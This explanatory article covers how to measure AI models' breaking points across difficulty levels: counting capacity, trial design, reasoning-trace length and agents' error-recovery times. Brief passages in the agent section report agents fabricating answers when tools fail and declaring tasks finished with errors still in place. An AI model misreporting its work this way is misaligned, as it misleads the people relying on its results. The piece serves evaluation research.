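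The same experiment tested whether writing long numbers causes the errors. Asking for the answer in English words raised the boundary in some of the seven configurations that followed the instructions and lowered it in others, with no change at the median. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100, and these errors persisted when it had to answer in words. Since it reasons before answering, it could still have lost the hundred in its reasoning.

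An evaluator may be testing a different model from the one named. Dai and Fan scanned eight of the Claude model names that a reseller offered, some of them aliases. The capacities and wrong answers they found were almost identical under every name, although the real models differ widely. The reseller later confirmed that one model was behind all eight names.

### What counting does and does not measure

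Reasoning did not help the typical model. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking that the setting had taken effect. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens. Seven models gained more than half their capacity, and two lost more than a third. In 16 of the pairs, the reasoning run had stopped at the token limit, so its capacity was only a lower bound. With four times as many tokens, six of these runs reached a real boundary, and the median change across all pairs rose to one item.

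This finding does not apply to other long tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 items, but it followed a chain of about 300 links, each naming the next word to look up. In a chain, the model can write down its place and find it again in the prompt, whereas identical items have nothing to distinguish one place from another.

Dai and Fan suspect that counting tests an ability agents need on long jobs, which is keeping track of something that changes at every step. They say they have not shown that good counting is necessary or sufficient for such work. Their best evidence is a correlation between counting capacity and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, measured in human working time. The correlation was 0.74 after allowing for general capability, but it rests on 24 models, and they found it by screening 66 benchmarks.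 The uncertainty was too large to tell whether adding counting capacity made predictions of the time horizon better or worse.

### How many trials a level needs

One question per length is enough for counting because neighbouring lengths are nearly the same task, so the fit can use their results to estimate accuracy at each length. This doesn't work for a puzzle with only ten usable sizes, where each size needs enough trials to estimate its accuracy separately.

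Levels with no successes are especially easy to over-read. The Wilson interval, which Dai and Fan use in their stopping rule, is a confidence interval for a success rate that still works near 0% and 100%. After $n$ failures in $n$ trials, its upper end is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. No successes in 10 trials leave an upper bound of 28%, and none in 25 leave 13%. It takes 73 straight failures to get down to 5%.

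Even showing that accuracy is below the 20% mark used for the transition width takes 16 straight failures, and showing that it is above the 80% mark takes 16 straight successes. In the worked example, the 20 failures at levels 7 and 8 show that accuracy is below 20% only when the two levels are combined, which gives an upper bound of 16%.

More trials help only if they are independent, so each should use a new random item instead of repeating the same puzzle.

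### Where to put the levels

Testing levels where the system always succeeds or always fails does little to locate the break, so the usual way to save tests is to run a coarse sweep followed by a fine one. The coarse sweep tests widely spaced levels across the whole range to find the last good level and the first bad one, and the fine sweep fills the gap between them. The coarse sweep is unreliable for judging steepness. With a half-success level of 100 and a width of 0.1, the whole fall spans ten lengths, so testing every 50th length could show accuracy dropping straight from near-perfect to almost zero.

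Spacing can also grow with length, because only the width relative to the half-success level matters. In a smaller version of their scan, which takes 210 questions instead of 800, Dai and Fan tested every length up to 60, every second length up to 200, every fifth up to 400 and every tenth up to 800.

*XLGoBench* applies the two stages on a larger scale. It first used Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, to find a suitable range of levels for each puzzle. It then spread 20 levels evenly over each range, for a total of about 140,000 prompts across four models and seven languages. One puzzle follows a merchant's wealth through a chain of 100 to 600 transactions, listed out of order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, needed easier levels than these ranges covered on three of the puzzles, including chains of only 10 transactions.

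Accuracy differed between languages mainly at the middle difficulty levels. On the merchant puzzle, Flash-Lite's accuracy at one level was about 61 points lower in Arabic than in English, although models did almost perfectly in every language at the easiest levels. A test confined to easy or impossible levels would have missed this gap.

Fitting a curve makes such comparisons more precise. With 50 questions, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 10 points. *XLGoBench* fits Raju and Netrapalli's two-parameter curve to all 20 levels at once, then refits it to 300 simulated sets of accuracies to estimate the uncertainty. The standard deviations of the largest gaps are mostly between 4 and 8 points. The curve fits closely, but this is weak evidence about the shape of the decline in accuracy, because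 almost any S-curve will match the levels where accuracy is near 100% or zero.

The scans cost about $2,100 for Gemini 3 Flash and $6,900 for GLM-5.1. *XLGoBench* suggests saving money by testing fewer of the easiest and hardest items. A few of each should remain, because without them careless errors on easy items or a recovery in accuracy on hard ones would go unnoticed.

### Letting the answers choose the next level

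Researchers in psychophysics, who measure things like the faintest tone a person can hear, use a method called a staircase. Each item is harder than the last if the previous answer was correct and easier if it was wrong. The difficulty then hovers around the level where half the answers are correct, because steps up and down are equally likely there.

Changing the rule changes the success rate at which the level settles. If the level rises only after three correct answers in a row and drops after any error, the two moves balance where $p^3 = 1/2$, at a success rate of 79%. The reverse rule, which lowers the level only after three errors in a row and raises it after any success, settles at 21%. Running both would give close estimates of the two ends of the transition, and hence its width, with few trials wasted on levels that are far too easy or too hard.

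A staircase assumes that accuracy only falls as the level rises. Qwen 2.5-32B, the 2024 model that did badly at odd list lengths, violates this assumption. A staircase that moved one length at a time would keep turning back at the first bad odd length and never reach the even lengths beyond it. A staircase also runs most of its trials close to the boundary, so testing the assumption requires a few fixed trials at other levels.

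### Many trials in one answer

In *Instruction Capacity*, published in October 2026, Kutomanov gets hundreds of trials from a single answer. The prompt lists replacement rules, such as "lake" to "stone", followed by a text of random nouns. The model must apply every rule to the text. Each occurrence of a listed word is one trial, and a program checks it. The rules never overlap, so a longer list cannot contradict itself, whereas the stacks of instructions in Anand and Chattaraj's study could.

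Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. The 2,958 requests contained 642,430 trials, or about 217 each. These trials are not independent, because some texts are harder than others and affect every trial in the answer. The fitted model therefore gives each request $j$ its own random shift $b_j$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = (\text{effects of load}) + b_j,$$

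where $\pi$ is the chance of a correct replacement. Kutomanov cites earlier work in which ignoring such links made standard errors up to three times too small.

Kutomanov estimated each effect separately in bins that each cover a doubling of the load before fitting smooth curves to the estimates, to avoid choosing a curve in advance. The number of rules alone was a poor measure of difficulty. With eight rules, the model made about half the replacements correctly in a text of eight different words, but almost all of them in a longer text with 64 different words. The two texts differed in the share of words that needed replacing.

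Instruction capacity is the number of rules at which the chance of a correct replacement falls to a chosen level, with other kinds of load held at fixed reference values. For a 95% chance, the capacity was about 37 or 38 rules, but only about 18 or 19 when every word of the text had to be replaced. As with counting, a capacity is hard to interpret without the test conditions.

Accuracy fell gradually as the list of rules grew. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43. If nothing else changed, the list would have to grow almost 90-fold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. With a constant error rate per step, about sevenfold growth would cause the same drop.

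That estimate covers lists of up to 128 rules. At 256 rules, all nine requests produced answers so disordered that the program could no longer match them to the text. Kutomanov treats this collapse as a separate kind of failure and leaves those requests out of the fit. A smooth curve up to 128 rules therefore doesn't rule out a sudden break between 128 and 256. Testing sizes in that range would show whether there is one. With only nine requests at 256 rules, we can conclude only that the success rate there is probably below 30%.

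## Reasoning traces and the length of explanations

The length of a model's output is easy to record for every run because it requires no grading. But "explanation length" can refer to at least four different texts, and their lengths need not increase together.

### What to count

Some providers hide a model's reasoning tokens and show the user a summary, whose length depends on how the provider condenses the reasoning. The answer may be one word or a list of a thousand moves, and the written justification is the part of the reply that argues for the answer, such as a proof.

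Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they disclose, which limits what evaluators can measure. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models infer other people's beliefs, plots response lengths for DeepSeek and Qwen models but leaves out o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI does not disclose their reasoning. A length curve requires only a count of the hidden tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues drew one for o3-mini. They needed the reasoning text to find where a correct solution first appeared, so they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for that analysis.

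How long a justification must be depends on the grader. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 proof problems to ten reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the results. "Vague argument" and "incomplete proof" were among the four most common faults, and a fuller proof might have avoided both. But the grader also marked some proofs incomplete because they correctly used an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. Guo and colleagues then told three of the models to argue rigorously and to prove any non-trivial theorem they relied on. Doubao 1.5 improved from 24.5% to 28%, o4-mini stayed at about 21%, and a newer version of DeepSeek R1 dropped from 37% to 32.5%.

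### Move lists inside the reasoning

The answer can also inflate the reasoning token count. In the Apple study, the prompt required models to write out the complete list of moves for any solution they explored in their reasoning, and again in the final answer. A hypothetical model might write one draft list at 10 tokens per move, plus 2,000 tokens of other reasoning regardless of the puzzle's size.

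| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the draft list | Other reasoning | All reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 2,000 | 2,070 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 2,000 | 2,310 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,000 | 3,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 2,000 | 4,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 2,000 | 7,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 2,000 | 12,230 |

The total grows almost sixfold between three and ten disks, although the model does no more planning at ten than at three. If the model stopped drafting the list at eleven disks and only described the method, the total would drop back to 2,000, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a sudden loss of effort.

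At twelve disks, the models could not have followed the instruction within the 64,000-token limit. Listing the moves once in the reasoning and again in the answer takes about 82,000 tokens, or 65,500 at the 8 tokens per move that Khan and colleagues counted.

The cleanest remedy is to ask for an answer of the same length at every level, such as a single move from somewhere in the middle of the solution. In Tower of Hanoi, however, a model could skip the procedure by using a formula that gives any move directly. The disk that moves at step $k$ is one more than the number of times 2 divides $k$. If the model has to give the full list of moves, the evaluator can count the tokens in move lists separately from the rest of the reasoning.

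### The rise and fall of reasoning tokens

Shojaee and colleagues plotted average reasoning tokens against puzzle size for all their reasoning models, which date from 2025. As puzzles grew, the models used more tokens while accuracy declined gradually, then began using fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed. They were usually still far below the token limit at that point. The drop in token use was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

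Move lists are unlikely to explain all of the drop in trace length. The drop appeared in most combinations of model and puzzle, and solutions to River Crossing and Blocks World grow only roughly in proportion to puzzle size. Traces also got shorter at the largest lookaheads in Rameshkumar and colleagues' graph test, although the path the models had to report kept getting longer.

The purpose of the extra text also changes with puzzle difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's reasoning and tested each one in the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached a correct one late, and on the hardest it found none. In Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, the candidates' accuracy fell or fluctuated as the reasoning went on. With five to seven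 disks, accuracy rose slightly, and with eight or more, almost all the candidates were wrong.

The continued writing on easy puzzles is called "overthinking", but the extraction method can exaggerate it. The team recorded each distinct move list only once, where it first appeared. If Claude found the solution, wrote it out again as a check and then tried one wrong alternative, the record would contain a correct list early and only a wrong one later.

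Splitting the trace length at the first correct solution would be more informative, because the part before that point measures search and the part after it measures checking or waste. In a run that never reaches a correct solution, the search length is censored at the length of the whole trace.

### Why models might write less on harder puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues interpret the fall in reasoning length as a limit on how far the models' reasoning effort can scale with difficulty. But a simple limit would make length level off rather than drop, so their interpretation requires a further mechanism to explain the drop.

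If training discouraged very long outputs, the models may have learned to abbreviate. The record of first errors is evidence against Lawsen's claim that they merely shortened their answers, but they could still have shortened their reasoning and made more mistakes as a result. They may also have learned to stop early on problems they were unlikely to solve, which could be a sensible use of tokens.

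The distribution of run lengths is an easy first check. If a model abandons some attempts, its runs at the same level should fall into a short group and a long group, with the short group growing as the puzzles get harder. If every run shrinks by a similar amount, a general habit of abbreviating is more plausible.

Intervening in the reasoning would give stronger evidence. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can block the token that ends the reasoning until the model has written as much as it did at its peak. If accuracy recovers, the model had been stopping too soon, but if accuracy stays at zero, the missing text did not cause the failure.

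An evaluator could test whether a model is abbreviating or giving up by keeping the same puzzle and asking for a much shorter answer. If the reasoning returns to its earlier length, that would suggest the model had shortened it because the required answer was long. If the reasoning stays short, the evaluator could add to the prompt that the puzzle has a solution and that partial solutions earn credit. This should affect a model that gives up on hard problems more than one that abbreviates everything.

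### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

All of these explanations assume that reasoning length normally follows difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this on mazes, where difficulty has an exact measure. They used A\*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always expands the one with the lowest value of

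$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the number remaining. For each cell that A\* adds to the list or expands, the program writes one entry in a trace. The difficulty of a maze is the number of these operations, so a harder maze has a proportionally longer trace.

The researchers generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid with Wilson's algorithm. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch to write the A\* trace of a maze, followed by the path. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind.

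On those mazes, the length of the model's traces roughly followed the length of the true traces. The link disappeared on mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project that trained transformers on A\* traces. On 100 grids with no walls, the model produced a valid path for only 5, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs.

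Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The main text relies on scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and it treats points far from the line $y = x$ as a sign of little correlation. If a model's traces were always twice as long as A\*'s, every point would be off that line, but the correlation would be perfect. The empty grids can also take A\* more work than they appear to. Every cell in the rectangle between start and goal lies on some shortest path, so all these cells have the same $f$, and A\* may expand many of them depending on how it breaks ties.

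The model is also very different from a commercial reasoning model, since it learned a single task by imitating a single algorithm. Still, the experiment shows that trace length can track difficulty on familiar problems and stop tracking it on unfamiliar ones.

This is a problem for sweeps because the largest puzzles are usually also the rarest in the training data. An evaluator can separate the effects of size and familiarity by changing how familiar a puzzle looks without changing its solution. Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks, which Raju and Netrapalli used to test for memorisation, would also work here. If the reasoning gets longer or shorter when only the labels change, the number of moves cannot explain the difference.

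### Long replies and wrong answers

Long replies are often wrong. Zhang and colleagues rated logic problems by their operators and steps, and also grouped model replies by length. They measured the length of the visible reply, which contained written reasoning and an answer of true, false or uncertain.

| Length of reply (approximate tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 24–63 | 94.7% |
| 63–102 | 80.3% |
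| 102–141 | 63.5% |
| 141–180 | 49.1% |
| 180–220 | 39.8% |
| 220–259 | 40.5% |
| 259–415 | 42.9% |

The paper describes this as a monotonic decline to below 40% in the tail, where 33% is the accuracy expected from guessing. In the table, however, accuracy is lowest in the fifth group and slightly higher in the two longest groups.

Reply length also rose with the complexity score, with a correlation of 0.65 on problems whose answer was "true", 0.62 on "false" and 0.49 on "uncertain". Harder problems could produce both longer replies and more mistakes, so the table does not show that writing more causes errors.

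This effect can be strong. Suppose a model answers 100 easy problems in 50 tokens each and gets 90 right, and answers 100 hard problems in 200 tokens each and gets 40 right. Right and wrong replies are equally long within each set, but across both sets the right replies average 96 tokens and the wrong ones 179.

The comparison therefore has to stay within a level. One way to do this for all levels at once is to fit

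$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = a_k + b\,\ln T,$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of a correct answer, $T$ is the length and $a_k$ is a separate constant for each level $k$. A negative $b$ means that longer replies are more often wrong among problems of the same level. Even this would not prove that length does the harm, because problems at one level still differ in difficulty.

### A length limit that resembles overthinking

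Gong and colleagues report more direct evidence that long reasoning hurts. One of their benchmarks, HiToM, has stories in which people move objects and leave the room. Its questions form a five-level sweep, from order 0, which asks where an object really is, to order 4, which asks where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 (2025) and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3 (2024).

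| Order | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 60.8% |

R1's wrong answers clustered at lengths of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and most of the long ones came from the higher orders. On the same benchmark, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. The researchers also cut off the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, another 2025 model, after 1,500 tokens and forced it to answer. Its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, higher than the 55.8% it scored without reasoning. They call the pattern a collapse of slow thinking.

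The output limit might explain much of it. Gong and colleagues allowed at most 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. At four to five characters per token, the limit is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters, the range where R1's errors are concentrated. A reply that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, however good the reasoning was. Forcing an answer at 1,500 tokens would then help by guaranteeing that there is one. Similarly, the best cut-off for Qwen3-32B on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, which hardly shortens the reasoning but leaves a little room for the answer.

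If the limit also applied to o3, higher effort would have led to more unfinished replies. On the two benchmarks with simpler questions, the effort setting made little difference, which fits both explanations. Counting the truncated replies at each order would show which explanation is right. Without that count, R1's steep fall from order 0 to order 4 could largely be an artefact of the limit.

### How to record length

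An evaluator who reports length should state which text the count covers and how many runs hit the limit. Truncated runs are censored observations, and leaving them out can create a fall that never happened. Suppose the limit is 64,000 tokens, and five runs at each of two levels would have these lengths without it:

| Level | Lengths in thousands of tokens | True mean | Mean without truncated runs | Median |
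|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Harder | 30, 45, 50, 90, 100 | 63 | 42 | 50 |

The true mean rises by 18,000 tokens, but the mean of the finished runs falls by about 3,000. The median is reliable here because fewer than half the runs reached the limit. Format filters can lower the mean in the same way, because a reply cut off at the limit often lacks a readable answer. The Apple team's filter probably had little such effect, because most of their runs ended far below the limit.

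Right and wrong answers need separate length curves. Answers go from nearly all right to nearly all wrong across a break, so the average length over all answers can change even if the average within each group stays the same. The full distribution of lengths is also worth showing, because an average can hide very different responses. On problems whose answer was "uncertain", Zhang and colleagues saw some very short replies and some long derivations, and the average length would be typical of neither.

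The effort setting has to stay the same throughout a sweep. A second sweep at another setting can then show whether the peak in length depends on it. Comparing models is harder because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Shojaee and colleagues made lengths comparable by using one tokenizer for all the reasoning text they could read. For hidden reasoning, an evaluator has to rely on the provider's count.

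### Length as an early warning

In the Apple results, reasoning traces began to shorten too late to warn of falling accuracy. Accuracy was already declining while the traces were still getting longer, and they began to shorten at about the complexity level where accuracy collapsed. An evaluator also has to test higher levels to recognise a peak in trace length, and those tests already show the accuracy at those levels.

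Length might be more useful after deployment, when nobody has the correct answers. A user could compare the length of a new run with the lengths recorded in a sweep of the same task. But there is no simple rule for which lengths should raise suspicion. Long replies were usually wrong on the logic problems, whereas o3-mini wrote less on the puzzles it failed. Dai and Fan's counting test also showed that length is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning helps.

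A proper test would fix the warning rule in advance, for example two consecutive levels with a median length below the peak. The evaluator would then apply the rule to models and tasks not used to choose it, and record how many levels before the half-success level the warning came and how often no break followed a warning. The rule would also have to give earlier or more reliable warnings than watching for the first level where accuracy drops below 90%.

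## Agent traces and recovery time

An agent's trace is the record of its actions, their results and any reasoning it wrote. An agent can often correct a wrong move, while a model that has to write out a complete solution in a single attempt usually cannot. The agent's trace can therefore include corrections as well as errors, and an evaluator can measure how long the corrections took.

### Onset, recognition and recovery

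The onset of an error is the step at which it first occurs. Recognition is the first step at which the agent mentions the error or does something specific to correct it. Recovery is the first step at which the error no longer blocks the task. In one trace from *When to Intervene?*, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3. It typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognized the error at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8. The recovery time is five steps, two from onset to recognition and three from recognition to recovery.

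Recognition is the hardest of these to establish. An agent may switch back and forth between two product pages and then pick the right product without remarking on the wasted clicks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into agents' tools and had a language model judge the agents' reactions. When the judge had to distinguish between no reaction, an acknowledgement and an anomaly that the agent explained away, its agreement with a human coder was only 0.47 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the judgement was a simple yes or no.

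Recording the stages separately is still useful because a recovery rate alone can hide differences between models. In Kraishan's tests of three model families from 2025 or earlier, the reasoning versions noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts (by 9.3 percentage points) but changed their plan more often (by 10.4 points). The two kinds recovered about equally often.

### Steps, tokens and seconds

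Steps are the easiest unit of recovery time to count, and they don't depend on hardware speed. But a step can be a single click or a script that runs fifty commands, so step counts are comparable only between agents with the same tools. Token counts also include the reasoning between actions, which can be 200 tokens or 20,000 for the same one-step correction. Seconds measure how long a user waits or how long an error can do damage. They also include network delays and the time a person takes to approve an action, so two traces with the same steps and tokens can have different recovery times.

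Agents can rank differently depending on whether recovery time is measured in steps, tokens or seconds. An agent that repairs an error in two steps, 9,000 tokens and 70 seconds recovers faster in steps than one that needs five steps, 1,500 tokens and 20 seconds, but slower in tokens and seconds. Logging all three adds almost no overhead.

In a sweep, the evaluator also needs to know the shortest possible repair at each complexity level. Undoing a wrong entry may take one step in a short form and four in a long one. If recovery time rises from one step to four between those levels, the agent has not become worse at recovering.

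### Self-recovery in 1,259 traces

*When to Intervene?* (October 2026) measures how often agents repair their own errors without outside help. Its 1,259 traces come from two existing collections and contain 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of them.

| Tasks | Model | Errors | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
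| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| Web | GPT-5 (2025) | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

Two language models first labelled the errors independently. For each error, they recorded the onset, any recognition and recovery, and the visible state that would prove recovery. Three researchers then checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole trace again and discussed it until they agreed. Several failed attempts at one repair counted as a single error, but an error that came back after a confirmed repair counted as a new one.

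The web traces come from a different model and different agent software, so the low share on web tasks does not show that web errors are harder to repair. The traces also lack the original screenshots, so the labellers had less evidence to confirm a recovery and may have recorded some real repairs as failures.

Agents usually recognised an error about one step after its onset. Repair times varied more, though 73.3% of the desktop errors that agents both recognised and repaired needed no more than two further steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the labellers found no separate moment of recognition.

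ReCoF, a predictor trained in the same study, uses up to five steps of context to forecast whether an agent will repair an error that has just occurred. On the desktop tasks, it caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that went unrepaired, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct.

### Repaired errors and finished tasks

In the 727 traces with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired only some. A trace needs at least two errors to count as partly recovered, so that group excludes single-error traces, which were probably easier to complete. Its low completion rate therefore does not show that partial recovery is useless. Easy tasks may also lead to both more repairs and more completions, so these figures do not measure how much the repairs themselves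 helped.

The 20.6% is also evidence that an agent can leave some errors uncorrected without affecting the result.

Agents also seemed to benefit from earlier repairs. After repairing one error, they repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same trace, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Sinha and colleagues that mistakes in a model's history lower its later accuracy, because a history that contains a successful repair is different from one that contains only mistakes. Selection could also explain the result, since an error type that an agent has already repaired is more likely to be one it can repair. To show that the earlier repair itself helps, an experiment would need to start agents from the same later error with and without that repair in the history.

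### Simulated recovery times

Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts a measure from reliability engineering, the mean time to recovery, to systems of several cooperating agents. It divides each recovery into three parts:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}}.$$

Recovery time can be divided into the time taken to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out. Measuring these separately is useful because a slow detector and a slow repair need different improvements. However, the formal definition starts the clock when the system detects the fault, so it excludes detection time. An evaluator should start the clock when the fault begins. Otherwise, an error that goes unnoticed for an hour and is then fixed in seconds will seem to have lasted only seconds.

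To test the measure, Or ran a small workflow 200 times. It was built with LangGraph, a library for connecting agents. The workflow retrieved a news article for a query and treated low similarity between the two as a fault, and some random faults were added. It then picked one of four responses by weighted random choice. The median recovery time was 6.21 seconds overall. By response, it was 4.46 seconds for retrying a tool, 5.94 for making a new plan, 6.99 for returning to an earlier state and 12.22 for asking a person to approve.

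The program simulated the delays for choosing and carrying out a response. Human approval was slowest because the simulation set its delay to be long, so using a better language model would not change it. The four responses account for all 200 runs, so every run ended in a recovery. The experiment shows that the software can log and combine the times, but it cannot show whether a model would notice its own error, choose a suitable response or make the repair correctly, or how any of this changes with difficulty. The measure still needs testing on real traces, as Or acknowledges.

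The paper's summary figure, the "normalized recovery ratio", is also easy to misread. Faults came 6.73 seconds apart on average, so the ratio is $1 - 6.21/6.73 = 0.077$, which is a lower bound on the share of time the system works normally. The paper's formula for that share gives $6.73/(6.73 + 6.21)$, or 52%. That leaves 48% for corrections, whereas Or concludes that they took roughly 8% of the system's time.

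### Repairs outside the model

In real systems, too, the software around the model handles some recoveries. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that keeps a map of interchangeable tools. When a payment service fails, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds another route, and the system calls the language model only if no route is left. Over 19 test scenarios, the system made 9 model calls, compared with 123 for an agent that consulted the model about every decision. Both handled the scenarios correctly. A user would rightly credit the product with fast recovery, but the result is little evidence of the model's own ability to recover.

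The software can also prevent an agent from recovering. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made files unreadable and at first blocked agents from changing the permissions. With the block in place, DeepSeek-V4 reached a correct answer in 9.7% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, in 0%. Without it, the figures rose to 81.9% and 4.2%, so the block had hidden a large difference between the models.

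*AgentDojo*, a benchmark for agents, ends a run when the model's reply contains no valid action. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents therefore never recovered from corrupted replies of this kind, but recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of badly formed tool calls. The 0% recovery rate is an artefact of the benchmark, which ended the run before the agent could try again.

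### A median that improves as recovery gets worse

Suppose an evaluator collects ten errors at an easy level and ten at a hard one. At the easy level, the agent repairs five of them, after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 steps. At the hard level, it repairs three, after 1, 1 and 2 steps. The median recovery time falls from two steps to one, so the agent seems to recover faster at the hard level even though it repairs fewer errors. The median falls because it includes only completed repairs, and the agent no longer completes the slow ones.

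The recovery rates, 50% and 30%, show the decline at once. They say nothing about speed, though, so the evaluator also needs a survival curve, which gives the share of errors still unrepaired after each number of steps. If every unrepaired error stayed under observation for at least ten steps, the curves are:

| Steps since the error | Still unrepaired, easy level | Still unrepaired, hard level |
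|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% |

In the first step, the agent repairs errors slightly faster at the hard level. It repairs no more hard errors after the second step, but it continues to repair easy ones and has fixed half of them by step 5. At the hard level, the median recovery time over all ten errors is more than ten steps, and the evaluator should report it that way. To get a single number for each level, the evaluator can average how long errors remain unrepaired within the first ten steps, counting each error that is never repaired as ten. This average is 6.3 steps at the easy level and 7.4 at the hard level.

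Real runs end at different times, so some errors stay under observation for only a step or two. The Kaplan–Meier estimate handles these censored observations:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of errors repaired at step $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still unrepaired and under observation just before it. Suppose two of the seven unrepaired errors at the hard level occurred one step before the run ended. The agent repairs two of the ten errors at step 1, which leaves 80% unrepaired. At step 2, only six errors remain under observation and the agent repairs one of them, so the estimate is $0.8 \times 5/6$, or 67% unrepaired. The plain recovery rate of 30% is slightly too low here, because it counts as failures two errors that the agent had only one step to repair.

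The method assumes that errors whose observation was cut short were as likely to be repaired as the rest. This is reasonable when a run hits a fixed step limit, provided that stuck agents don't reach the limit sooner after their errors. An agent that gives up, or declares the task finished with the error still in place, can no longer recover, so its error should stay in the count as unrepaired to the end.

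*When to Intervene?* shows the same problem in real data. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Yet each model's median recovery time was two steps on the wider set of tasks that the three shared, because the timing covers only repaired errors. On the web tasks, the agent repaired fewer than half of its errors, so the three-step median describes a minority of them. On the desktop tasks, agents repaired 54.8% of errors. If every unrepaired error counts as lasting longer than the repaired ones, the median over all desktop errors is at about the 91st percentile of the recorded recovery times, well above two steps.

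### Correct solutions in reasoning traces

The closest thing to a published sweep of recovery is the Apple team's analysis of where correct solutions appear in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, as puzzles get larger. The analysis does not involve agents, but a model that writes down a wrong solution and later a right one has recovered from an error before giving its answer.

On this reading, there is little recovery to measure on the small puzzles, because the correct solution often came first. It came late on medium puzzles and never on the largest, so an average over only the traces with a correct solution would leave out the largest puzzles. The Apple team avoided this by plotting the wrong solutions as well.

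The analysis does not give recovery times, because it records each solution's position as a fraction of the trace, and traces differ in length. A correct solution halfway through a 4,000-token trace comes after 2,000 tokens, while one a quarter of the way through a 16,000-token trace comes after 4,000 but looks earlier on the plot. A wrong solution may also be an idea the model was only trying out, in which case there was no error to recover from. A recovery sweep would count the tokens from the first wrong solution the model accepts to the first correct one, and keep traces that never reach a correct one as censored.

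### Faults at several levels of difficulty

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) injects preset faults into agent tasks at four levels of complexity. It tests nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 100 tasks at each level. The faults are either error messages or plausible but wrong results, and they either go away after the first call or last for the rest of the run.

| Level | Alternatives to a failed tool | Average length of the task in tool calls |
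|---|---|---|
| C1 | none | 5.3 |
| C2 | a direct substitute | 5.8 |
| C3 | several interacting routes | 6.7 |
| C4 | several branches, each with alternatives | 11.0 |

Agents recovered most often at C2 and less often at C3 and C4. C1 was harder than C2 because an agent that permanently loses a tool at C1 has no other route, so the only correct response is to stop and report the problem. The levels therefore differ in the number of alternative routes as well as in task length. At C4, each branch can also have its own fault, so an agent may face several faults in one run. It is unclear which of these changes caused the decline from C2 to C4.

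Zhu and colleagues avoid the trap of the improving median by giving failed runs the worst possible score. For a run that meets a fault, the recovery cost is

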